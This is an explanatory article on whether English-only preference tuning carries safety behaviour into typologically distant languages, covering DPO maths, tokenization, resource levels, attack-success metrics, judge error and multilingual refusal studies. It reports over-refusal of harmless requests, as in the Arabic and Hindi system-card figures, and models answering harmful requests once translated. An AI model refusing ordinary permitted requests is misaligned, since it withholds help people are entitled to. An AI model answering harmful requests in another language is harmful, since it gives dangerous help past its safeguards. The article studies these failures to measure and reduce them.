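# Does English-Only Preference Tuning Carry Over to Typologically Distant Languages?

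## Preference tuning and the ways languages differ

Preference tuning is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark one answer in each pair as better, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. This is partly how models learn to give useful answers and to refuse requests for dangerous help. Most of the pairs are in English, but people also use the models in languages such as Turkish, Khmer and Basque, where training on English pairs may or may not affect the answers. Researchers use the term cross-lingual transfer for cases where training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another.

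### From raw text to preferred answers

In pretraining, the first stage, the network adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it. It does this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns its languages at this stage, some far more thoroughly than others. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions.

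Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, fixes that. Developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Preference tuning usually follows, using people's comparisons of two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that making such a comparison is often easier than writing an expert answer.

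The older way to use such comparisons is to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers typically build it by adding one layer to the instruction-tuned model to produce the score. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores. This probability is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is complex, and a bad reward model can spoil the result, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns.

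Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the RLHF objective: for any reward $r$, the best possible model $\pi^*$ has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before preference tuning, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting, and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, but it depends only on the request. When two answers to the same request compete, it cancels. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, what remains for each answer is $\beta$ times its shift, the change that tuning has made to its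 log probability:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Putting the shifts of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ into the Bradley–Terry model yields the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

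Suppose the request $x$ is "How do I get red wine out of a wool sweater?" The preferred answer $y_w$ might be "Blot it, don't rub, then dab on cold water with a little white vinegar," and the rejected answer $y_l$ might be "Stains can be difficult, and many products exist."

- $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole vinegar answer.
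- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the tuning gives to the same answer. The shift $s_\theta(x,y_w)$ is the log of the first probability minus the log of the second, so it is positive if tuning has made the answer likelier and negative if it has made it less likely.
- $s_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the same shift for the vague answer.
- $\beta$ scales the difference between the two.
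- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

At the start the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that after some training the first shift has risen to 2 and the second has fallen to −3, with $\beta = 0.1$. The difference between the shifts is 5, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, the loss falls to about 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

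For a refusal the formula stays the same. The request is then a harmful one and the preferred answer declines it.

### Why English pairs can affect Turkish at all

Nothing in the loss mentions language. The symbols $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ stand for strings of text, and if $\mathcal{D}$ is English, no Turkish string ever enters the average. But the model has one set of parameters $\theta$ for everything it does. Take a Turkish request $x'$ and a Turkish answer $y'$. After one small plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on the English pairs, the log probability of that answer changes by approximately

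$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx -\,\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

The product on the right is large when the Turkish answer depends on the same parameters, in the same way, as the English ones. If the model handled Turkish with an entirely separate set of parameters, the product would be zero and English tuning would do nothing in Turkish. So any effect must travel through parameters that the languages share, and through the internal representations which those parameters compute. (One candidate for such a representation is a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ.)

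The frozen reference model keeps DPO from badly damaging the model it tunes; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as an implicit form of the RLHF penalty. But the loss compares the two models only on the answers in $\mathcal{D}$. If those are all in English, the loss neither favors better Turkish answers nor keeps Turkish answers close to the reference model's. They can improve, stay the same or get worse, and the training loss does not measure which happens.

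RLHF adds another place where transfer can fail. If developers score Turkish answers with a reward model trained on English comparisons, the accuracy of the scores depends on how well the reward model itself transfers to Turkish.

### Family, word structure, order and script

"Unlike English" can mean several things, and they don't line up.

Linguists put languages in the same family when they can show that the languages descend from a common ancestor. English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi are Indo-European; Finnish and Hungarian are Uralic. A language isolate has no demonstrated relative, and the standard example is Basque, spoken around the western Pyrenees. Isolate status reflects a language's history, or the limits of the evidence for that history, and does not imply any particular kind of grammar.

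Languages also differ in word structure, or morphology, which linguists traditionally divide into three types. They illustrate these types with glosses, which translate a phrase piece by piece and put hyphens between the parts of a word.

- Isolating: each word is a single unit of meaning. Comrie, Haspelmath and Bickel, in *Leipzig Glossing Rules*, use the Indonesian sentence *Mereka di Jakarta sekarang*, "they in Jakarta now", meaning "they are in Jakarta now". (Indonesian does have prefixes and suffixes. This sentence happens to need none.)
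- Agglutinative: a word strings together pieces with one meaning each. Turkish *ev-ler-imiz-de* is "house-PLURAL-our-in", or "in our houses".
- Fusional: one ending packs several meanings that nobody can pull apart. In Spanish *habl-ó*, "she spoke", the single vowel *-ó* marks third person, singular, past tense and completed action.

The scheme is rough. In the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database of grammatical features, Bickel and Nichols object that it combines three variables that can vary independently: how tightly a marker attaches to its word, how many meanings it carries, and whether its form changes from one class of words to another. They code the first variable separately. A marker is isolating if it is a word by itself, concatenative if it attaches to a host word but remains separable, and nonlinear if it can't be cleanly separated from the host. Of the 165 languages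 in their table, they class 125 as exclusively concatenative and only 16 as exclusively isolating. They class Finnish, Basque and English alike as exclusively concatenative.

By that feature, English and Finnish are the same kind of language, but Finnish nouns have many more forms. An English noun has a singular, a plural and a possessive, while a Finnish noun has about fifteen cases in both singular and plural, and can also take a possessive suffix. Languages like Finnish and Turkish are called morphologically rich because they pack much grammatical information into the forms of their words. The typological distance between two languages, a single number that researchers compute from many structural features, therefore depends on which features they include.

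Word order and script each group the languages in yet another way. English puts the verb between the subject and object, and Finnish and Khmer usually do too, while Turkish, Basque and Japanese put it last by default. Turkish, Finnish, Basque, Indonesian and Vietnamese all use the Latin alphabet, but Hindi does not, even though it is distantly related to English. Khmer has its own script and normally leaves no spaces between words.

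### Tokenization

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. A token can be a whole word or part of one. Developers commonly build the list by repeatedly merging the character sequences that occur next to each other most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words stay whole. *Houses* might be one token or split into *house + s*. The Turkish word *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") might be split into *ev + ler + im + iz + de*, or in ways that ignore the grammar, such as *evl + erim + izde*. These splits are only illustrations, because each tokenizer cuts text differently.

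Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word in a language. For these two words, it would be one or two in English and three to five in Turkish. Part of that gap comes from counting by words. English needs three words to translate *evlerimizde*, so fertility would be higher in an agglutinative language even if the tokenizer handled both languages equally well. Script can also raise the number of tokens. A Khmer character takes three bytes in UTF-8, and a tokenizer with few Khmer entries may split it into single bytes, using three tokens for one letter.

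In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) state that fragmented tokenization makes refusals less reliable in morphologically rich languages and underrepresented scripts. They cite no study in that sentence. The hypothesis is plausible but needs testing against the others.

### How much text a language has

A language's resource level is how much text and how many tools exist for it. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues, used the number of Wikipedia pages to estimate the amount of raw text, and sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes.

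| Class | Their name for it | What exists | Examples | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.2% |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Greenlandic, Cherokee | 8.9% |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Lao, Zulu | 0.8% |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.1% |
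| 4 | The Underdogs | Much raw text, less labelled data | Hungarian, Vietnamese, Korean | 0.7% |
| 5 | The Winners | Much of both | English, Japanese, French | 0.3% |

The scale is useful but dated, and Wikipedia pages are a crude proxy for how much text is available in a language. Cebuano is in class 3, for example, but a single bot wrote most of the Cebuano Wikipedia. Many safety papers instead define a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) note that Swahili is low-resource by that rule, but they treat it as a middle case because developers can find more usable datasets for it than for Hausa. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about "low-resource languages" because they define the term differently, even if their findings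 for each language agree.

Studies need to separate these properties to learn which of them matters. Finnish is structurally far from English but has plenty of text. Khmer has little inflection and little text. If English-trained refusals held up in Finnish but failed in Khmer, that would suggest that scarce text is the problem and rich morphology is not, though Khmer's script or tokenization could also explain the failure. The classes of Joshi and colleagues offer further contrasts. Hungarian and Greenlandic both build long words, but Hungarian has far more text. Vietnamese and Lao both have almost no inflection, but they belong to different classes.

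In the same paper, Joshi and colleagues list structural features that occur in classes 0 to 2 but never in classes 3 to 5, and call them "ignored". Amharic has nine of them and its relative Arabic has none. In a test of matching English sentences to their translations, the error rate was 60.71% for Amharic and 7.8% for Arabic, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the ignored features. But Arabic has plenty of data, so by this definition it cannot have any ignored features. Differences in structure or in the quantity of data could therefore explain the gap equally well.

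### How English the field is

Commercial developers mostly keep their preference data secret, so open datasets have to serve as a guide. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared five widely used DPO datasets. Most are 96 to 99% English, and the exception, TuluDPO, is about 12% non-English. The conversations from which people draw such data are also mostly in English. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* collects a million chats from a public site where users compare models. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76.3% of a sample of 600 were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Some projects help offset this imbalance. *compar:IA* (2026), a comparison site run by the French government, had gathered more than 250,000 preference votes by February 2026, but French is also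 a class 5 language.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", and that when it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones.

Safety research has the same slant toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at the main language processing conferences from 2020 to 2024, and excluded 28% of them as off-topic. For 2024, it counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 others, and the imbalance had grown over the years. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Roughly half of the English-only papers never name the language they studied. Because the review selected papers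 with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, it missed work under other labels, such as toxicity. However, an independent count using another method found a similar imbalance. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found that 113 of 144 open safety datasets, or 78.5%, were exclusively English.

Newer reviews examine which languages make up the non-English remainder. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, examined 43 papers published up to June 2025. Of the datasets in those papers, 89.7% include a class 5 language and 7.7% a class 0 language. Fewer than 11% include a Uralic language, and fewer than 11% a Turkic one, so the standard examples of rich morphology are mostly missing. Isolates appear in 30.8% of the datasets, but this probably reflects the inclusion of Korean, which many classifications treat as an isolate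 and which is among the ten non-English languages covered most often. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed benchmarks up to 2026 and found that 7 of 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks they included for comparison. They chose those ten as examples of good method, so the contrast is weak evidence about ability benchmarks in general, but the ten do show that collecting native data in such languages is feasible.

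The question is how much of what a model learns from English preference pairs appears when the same request is written in a language unlike English, and which of that language's properties best predicts how much is lost.

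## What counts as alignment carrying over, and how it is measured

Claims that safety "transfers" between languages often conflate three quantities: how often the tuned model gives harmful answers in the target language, how far that rate is from the English rate, and how much tuning changed it. Suppose a developer tunes a model on English preference pairs, and the tuned model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Turkish. If the untuned model did so for only 12% of the Turkish requests, tuning has barely changed the model's behaviour in Turkish, even though the two languages now have the same rate.

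### Level, gap and transferred effect

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. The level of safety in a language is the ASR in that language. The gap is that ASR minus the same model's ASR in English. The transferred effect is the change in the other language's ASR caused by English tuning. In the Turkish example, the level is 10%, the gap is zero and the effect is a drop of two percentage points.

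To compare effects between languages, researchers need to put them on a common scale. Let $A_L$ be the ASR in language $L$, measured before and after tuning. The transfer ratio divides the drop in $L$ by the drop in English:

$$T_L = \frac{A_L^{\text{before}} - A_L^{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{en}}^{\text{before}} - A_{\text{en}}^{\text{after}}}$$

The relative reduction compares the drop with where the language started:

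$$R_L = \frac{A_L^{\text{before}} - A_L^{\text{after}}}{A_L^{\text{before}}}$$

A transfer ratio of 1 means the ASR fell by as many points in $L$ as in English, and a negative ratio means English tuning made the model less safe in $L$. Alignment leakage, the part of the tuned behaviour that is lost in $L$, is $1 - T_L$. A relative reduction of 1 means tuning removed every harmful answer.

The two formulas can rank languages differently, as these invented numbers show.

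| Language | ASR before | ASR after | Gap from English | Transfer ratio | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 10% | – | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| X | 40% | 10% | 0 points | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Y | 70% | 30% | 20 points | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Z | 12% | 10% | 0 points | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Y has the highest transfer ratio of the three languages but ends up the least safe. X and Z end up exactly as safe as English, but tuning lowered the ASR a lot in X and hardly at all in Z. This is partly because the ASR in Z could fall by at most 12 points, so its transfer ratio could not have exceeded 0.24.

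Each formula also becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. This happens to the transfer ratio when tuning hardly changes the English ASR, and to the relative reduction when a language's ASR is already low before tuning. With 100 test requests and a starting ASR of 3%, a single changed answer moves the relative reduction by about 33 percentage points. It makes sense to report both measures, along with the four raw rates.

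Helpfulness can be measured the same way using a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's. Tuning should raise the win rate, so the measure uses an increase instead of a drop.

Measuring transfer requires testing a model before and after English tuning. Most safety benchmarks test only the finished model, which gives its attack success rate in each language and the gaps between languages. If a commercial model has a low rate in Korean, English tuning may have carried over, the developer may have included Korean preference pairs, or the model may be bad at writing detailed Korean answers. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they have neither the model from before tuning nor its tuning data.

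The experimenter also has to choose which model counts as "before". Instruction tuning often includes some refusals, so starting from an instruction-tuned model measures what the preference pairs add and misses any refusals that had already carried over. A careful experiment would also tune another copy on English pairs unrelated to safety. If that copy's Turkish ASR falls as well, the English refusals don't explain all of the drop in the safety-tuned copy.

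### What distorts the rates

**Incomprehension.** A model that doesn't understand a Khmer request can't give a harmful answer to it. It may give a generic or irrelevant reply, which a scorer that checks only for harm will count as safe.

Failure to understand requests affects the two formulas differently. Suppose the model fails to understand a fraction $u$ of the requests in a language, both before and after tuning, and never answers those harmfully. If its ASR on the remaining requests is $A$, the measured ASR is $(1-u)A$. The factor $(1-u)$ cancels in the relative reduction but not in the transfer ratio. Language X could be such a case. If the model understands only two thirds of the requests in X, a fall from 60% to 15% on those becomes a measured fall from 40% to 10%. The relative reduction is 0.75 either way, but the transfer ratio is 0.9 on the requests the model understands and 0.6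 on all of them. The 0.6 is the relevant number for counting harmful answers, and the 0.9 for judging whether a learned refusal carries over.

One remedy is to score such replies separately. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a 2026 Stanford study of commercial models by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, gave irrelevant, incoherent or missing answers their own score and excluded them. These answers made up 0.7% of the total. Weaker models would probably produce more of them in languages with less text.

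English tuning might teach a model to refuse nearly everything in a language it handles badly. Its attack success rate (ASR) in that language would be close to zero, but it would be useless there. We can detect this with refusal selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 88 points.

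Computing it requires harmless requests in the same language, preferably on sensitive topics, and the harmful set should not contain any harmless ones. MultiJail, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, is supposed to consist entirely of harmful requests. When they had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English originals, it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One of these asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online, and a model that refuses to help is scored as safe.

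**Answers in the wrong language.** A model may meet a Basque request with a refusal in English. As far as ASR is concerned that is a success, and fairly so, since the model did no harm. In a helpfulness test it is more of a problem, because a judge model that reads English well may give a high score to an answer that the user can't read. English tuning could itself make English answers more common, and then a before-and-after comparison would mix a change in quality with a change of language. The fix is cheap: run a language identifier over the answers and report how many are in the language of the request. The scoring scale that Zhang and colleagues used has no entry for this. (Forced-choice tests avoid the problem, since the model only has to rank ready-made answers.)

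Most prompts in multilingual safety tests are translated from English, and some are mistranslated. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate all 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and noted problems in another 66. Together these make up 11% of the prompts, although the dataset's creators describe the translations as native. One prompt, for example, rendered "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car".

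In a before-and-after experiment, the same faulty prompts appear both times, so they can't produce a drop in ASR by themselves, but they can hide one. If a harmful request is mistranslated as a question about warming a car, a model that has learned to refuse the original request should still answer the mistranslated one as before.

**Judge error.** Tests of this size rely on a language model to grade the answers, and it may be less accurate in some languages. If it misses a fixed share of harmful answers, the arithmetic is the same as for incomprehension. For example, if the judge misses a fifth of them in X and none in English, the measured rate in X would fall from 32% to 8%. The relative reduction would stay at 0.75, but the transfer ratio would drop from 0.60 to 0.48. False alarms are worse because they add apparent harmful answers that tuning cannot remove, which lowers both measures.

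Researchers check a judge against people, often with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. Zhang and colleagues had two evaluators grade 300 answers, 30 per language, and compared their grades with those of the judge, GPT-5.2. Agreement was good overall, with a kappa of 0.80 for one evaluator and 0.83 for the other, but it varied by language. Both evaluators always agreed with the judge in Arabic, while one reached only 0.61 in Bengali. Thirty answers per language are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences. Native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The check relied on Google Translate for the other languages, so the Swahili and Javanese results partly reflect the quality of the translations.

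Changing the judge can also change the measured attack success rate (ASR). When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the ASR of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase of almost half. Many gaps between languages are smaller than that, so the same judge has to grade every language, both before and after tuning.

Other studies have checked their judges less thoroughly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, describes one in which the researchers acknowledged that GPT-4 was a weaker judge in Arabic than in English but did not measure the difference. In another, a judge ranked the same answers five times in shuffled order, and only 8.4% of the answers it had placed at the top stayed there in all five rounds.

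### Separating the model, the request and the language

An ASR also doesn't show the cause of a failure. The model may be unsafe in general, the request may be hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or the problem may be specific to one request in one language. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. They treated models as the students and safe responses as correct answers.

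The study tested 61 configurations of 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, with each model run at up to four randomness settings. Each configuration received MultiJail's 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), for a total of 1.9 million responses. Repetition was useful because models often refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next, especially in the low-resource languages. In a simulation with a single underlying safety trait, that trait accounted for 24% of the variation with one response per request and 73% with ten.

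The probability of a safe answer from model $j$ to request $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

- $\theta_j$ is how safe the model is overall.
- $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts that for the language. It is negative if this particular model is less safe in $L$ than its overall safety would suggest.
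- $\beta_i$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every model.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is what remains: the extra difficulty of this request in this language. A positive value is a language-specific penalty.
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition.

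In an invented example, $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = 1$ and $\beta = -2$, which makes the request fairly easy. In English the bracket is $1 - (-2) = 3$, so the model answers safely with probability $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. In another language, let $\delta = -0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. If the request has no penalty of its own, so that $\tau = 0$, the bracket is $0.7 - (-1.5) = 2.2$ and the probability is 0.90. With $\tau = 1.5$, the bracket falls to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67. The request's own penalty therefore raises the model's failure rate in that language from a tenth to about a third.

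Converting the probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a safe answer divided by the chance of an unsafe one, undoes $\sigma$. The difference between the other language and English is then

$$\alpha_i\,(\delta_{jL} - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL}).$$

Both $\theta$ and $\beta$ drop out, so the comparison doesn't depend on how safe the model is overall or how hard the request is in English. The result is still a gap, though, and the equation has no term for the model before tuning.

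*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, uses a simpler version that sets every $\tau$ to zero, which assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption, but without it, one can't tell from the answers alone whether Swahili is hard in general or many separate Swahili requests are hard. They therefore chose as anchors the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held $\tau$ close to zero for those. For the rest, they used a statistical prior that pulls $\tau$ toward zero unless the data support a different value.

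The estimates depend somewhat on which language takes the role of English in the model. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other languages in that role and compared the lists of the 100 largest penalties. On average, two lists shared 38% of their combined entries, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The penalties therefore aren't noise, but the method isn't precise enough to give confidence in the estimate for a single request.

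The penalties improve predictions. On held-out answers, the full model scored 0.940, compared with 0.888 without $\tau$, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.875 on a language left out of the fit. On a new model family it scored 0.834, which was worse than using the average safety rate for that request in that language (0.863).

Zhang and colleagues counted a request as penalised in a language if its $\tau$ was larger than the size of that language's general effect, $|\gamma_L|$. Excluding the anchors, 44% of requests were penalised in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, the two languages with the least text. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27% and didn't consistently follow the amount of text. Large penalties were more common for theft, other property crime and weapons than for abstract subjects such as discrimination.

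Bad translation does not explain $\tau$ for most requests. The correlation between automatic scores of translation quality and $\tau$ was about −0.10, so quality explains roughly 1% of the variation. With native speakers' ratings, the correlation was −0.01. Badly translated prompts did have a higher average $\tau$ (0.58, against 0.13 for well-translated ones), but they are rare, so they account for some of the most extreme cases and very little else.

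Culture may explain a bit more. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme penalties and found that 12 contained a concept foreign to their culture or wording that no longer seemed threatening. Typical examples were American slurs and institutions such as the FBI. Without a matching set of ordinary prompts for comparison, it is hard to know whether 12 is a lot.

### The English reversal

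English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, even though developers do most of their tuning in English. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's attack success rate (ASR) was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok variants that answer without reasoning first, it was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models tended to follow the pattern most people would expect, with their highest ASRs in Swahili or Javanese.

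Settings of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 configurations are not independent cases. Counting each model once gives 6 out of 16.

This reversal could occur if Grok did no harm in Bengali only because it failed to understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini sort Grok's replies into genuine answers and signs of incomprehension, and only 2.2% showed incomprehension. Correcting for these replies changed the ASR by less than one point, and English stayed 6 to 9 points above every low-resource language. They also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. The audit covered only the Grok family, which they considered the only one with possible signs of the problem. It would also miss cases where the model refuses because it recognises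 one alarming word but understands little else.

The reversal also appeared on XSafety, a machine-translated benchmark, in 22 of 53 configurations, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of MultiJail. Compared with MultiJail, eight GPT configurations newly showed the reversal and eight Grok configurations no longer did. The choice of requests evidently affects which models show the reversal, so it is hard to call it a fixed trait of a model family.

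Nobody has a tested explanation for the reversed gap. Requests originally written in English might work best in English, though Zhang and colleagues think that unlikely to be the whole story. Developers might also have balanced helpfulness and caution differently. A reversed gap is not evidence of unusually good transfer, because a model with little safety tuning in any language could show one just by being more forthcoming in English.

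### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers publish some safety rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports separate results for seven languages, covering both clearly harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Subtracting one rate from the other only approximates refusal selectivity, because a harmless answer to a harmful request may be a safe redirection instead of a refusal.

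| Language | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% | 98.74 points |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% | 99.26 points |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% | 99.18 points |
| Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% | 99.08 points |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% | 98.90 points |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% | 98.78 points |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% | 98.72 points |

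English again had the highest rate of harmful answers. Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 0.89% of the harmful requests in English, nearly seven times the 0.13% in Arabic. But it also refused about three times as many harmless requests in Arabic as in English, and the two differences almost exactly cancel. In Arabic and Hindi, the model seems more cautious with all requests but no better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The differences are small, and Anthropic gives no error margins for individual languages.

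Opus 4.5 was also least safe in English, at 99.48%, but this reversal doesn't hold for all of the same company's models. Of two smaller models in the same card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in English (98.60%) and worst in Korean (97.09%), and Haiku 4.5 did best in English and French, which tied.

The cards for three later models pool the seven languages into one figure. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 gave harmless answers to 97.98% of harmful requests in May 2026, and Opus 5 to 96.34% in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports 94.67%, with no refusals of harmless requests. A pooled rate can hide a much lower rate in one language. If every language had the same number of requests, 94.67% could mean 97% in six languages and about 81% in the seventh.

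Readers also can't treat the declining figures as a trend from February onward, because Anthropic switched to a newer judge model for the Opus 4.8 card. The new judge catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless. The rates depend on standing instructions as well as tuning. Fable 5.1's rate was 99.53% with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's own app.

All seven languages have plenty of text, and none is Turkic, Uralic or as poorly documented as Javanese. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic compares accuracy in English with accuracy in several low-resource languages, but this tests competence, and a model can be competent in a language without refusing harmful requests in it.

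## English-only tuning against harmful output

Early evidence on English-only safety tuning was discouraging. In 2023 and 2024, several teams found that models that refused a harmful request in English would often answer it in translation. Most of these teams tested only finished models, so they measured the gap between languages but not how well English tuning transferred. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tuned the models themselves. They targeted toxicity rather than compliance with harmful requests, and their result was much better, with the tuning generalizing across languages.

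### Toxic continuations in 17 languages

Li and colleagues studied detoxification, in which a model gets the beginning of a text and should continue it without insults, threats or obscenity. They ran DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation to prefer and a toxic one to reject.

They then tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated them. The main measure is a strict one, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

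| Model | Parameters | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.92 |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.86 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.69 |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.59 |

The larger models improved less, but size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues updated every parameter of the two small models. In the other four they trained only small add-on modules, which hold less than 2% of the trainable parameters. When they tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM both ways, the version with add-on modules stayed more toxic than the fully tuned one.

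The tuning made the continuations somewhat less predictable to a separate language model, a common sign of worse fluency. Part of this effect is an artefact, because about 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words and a polite continuation of an abusive text is bound to be less predictable. Scores on ability tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese barely changed in the one model tested.

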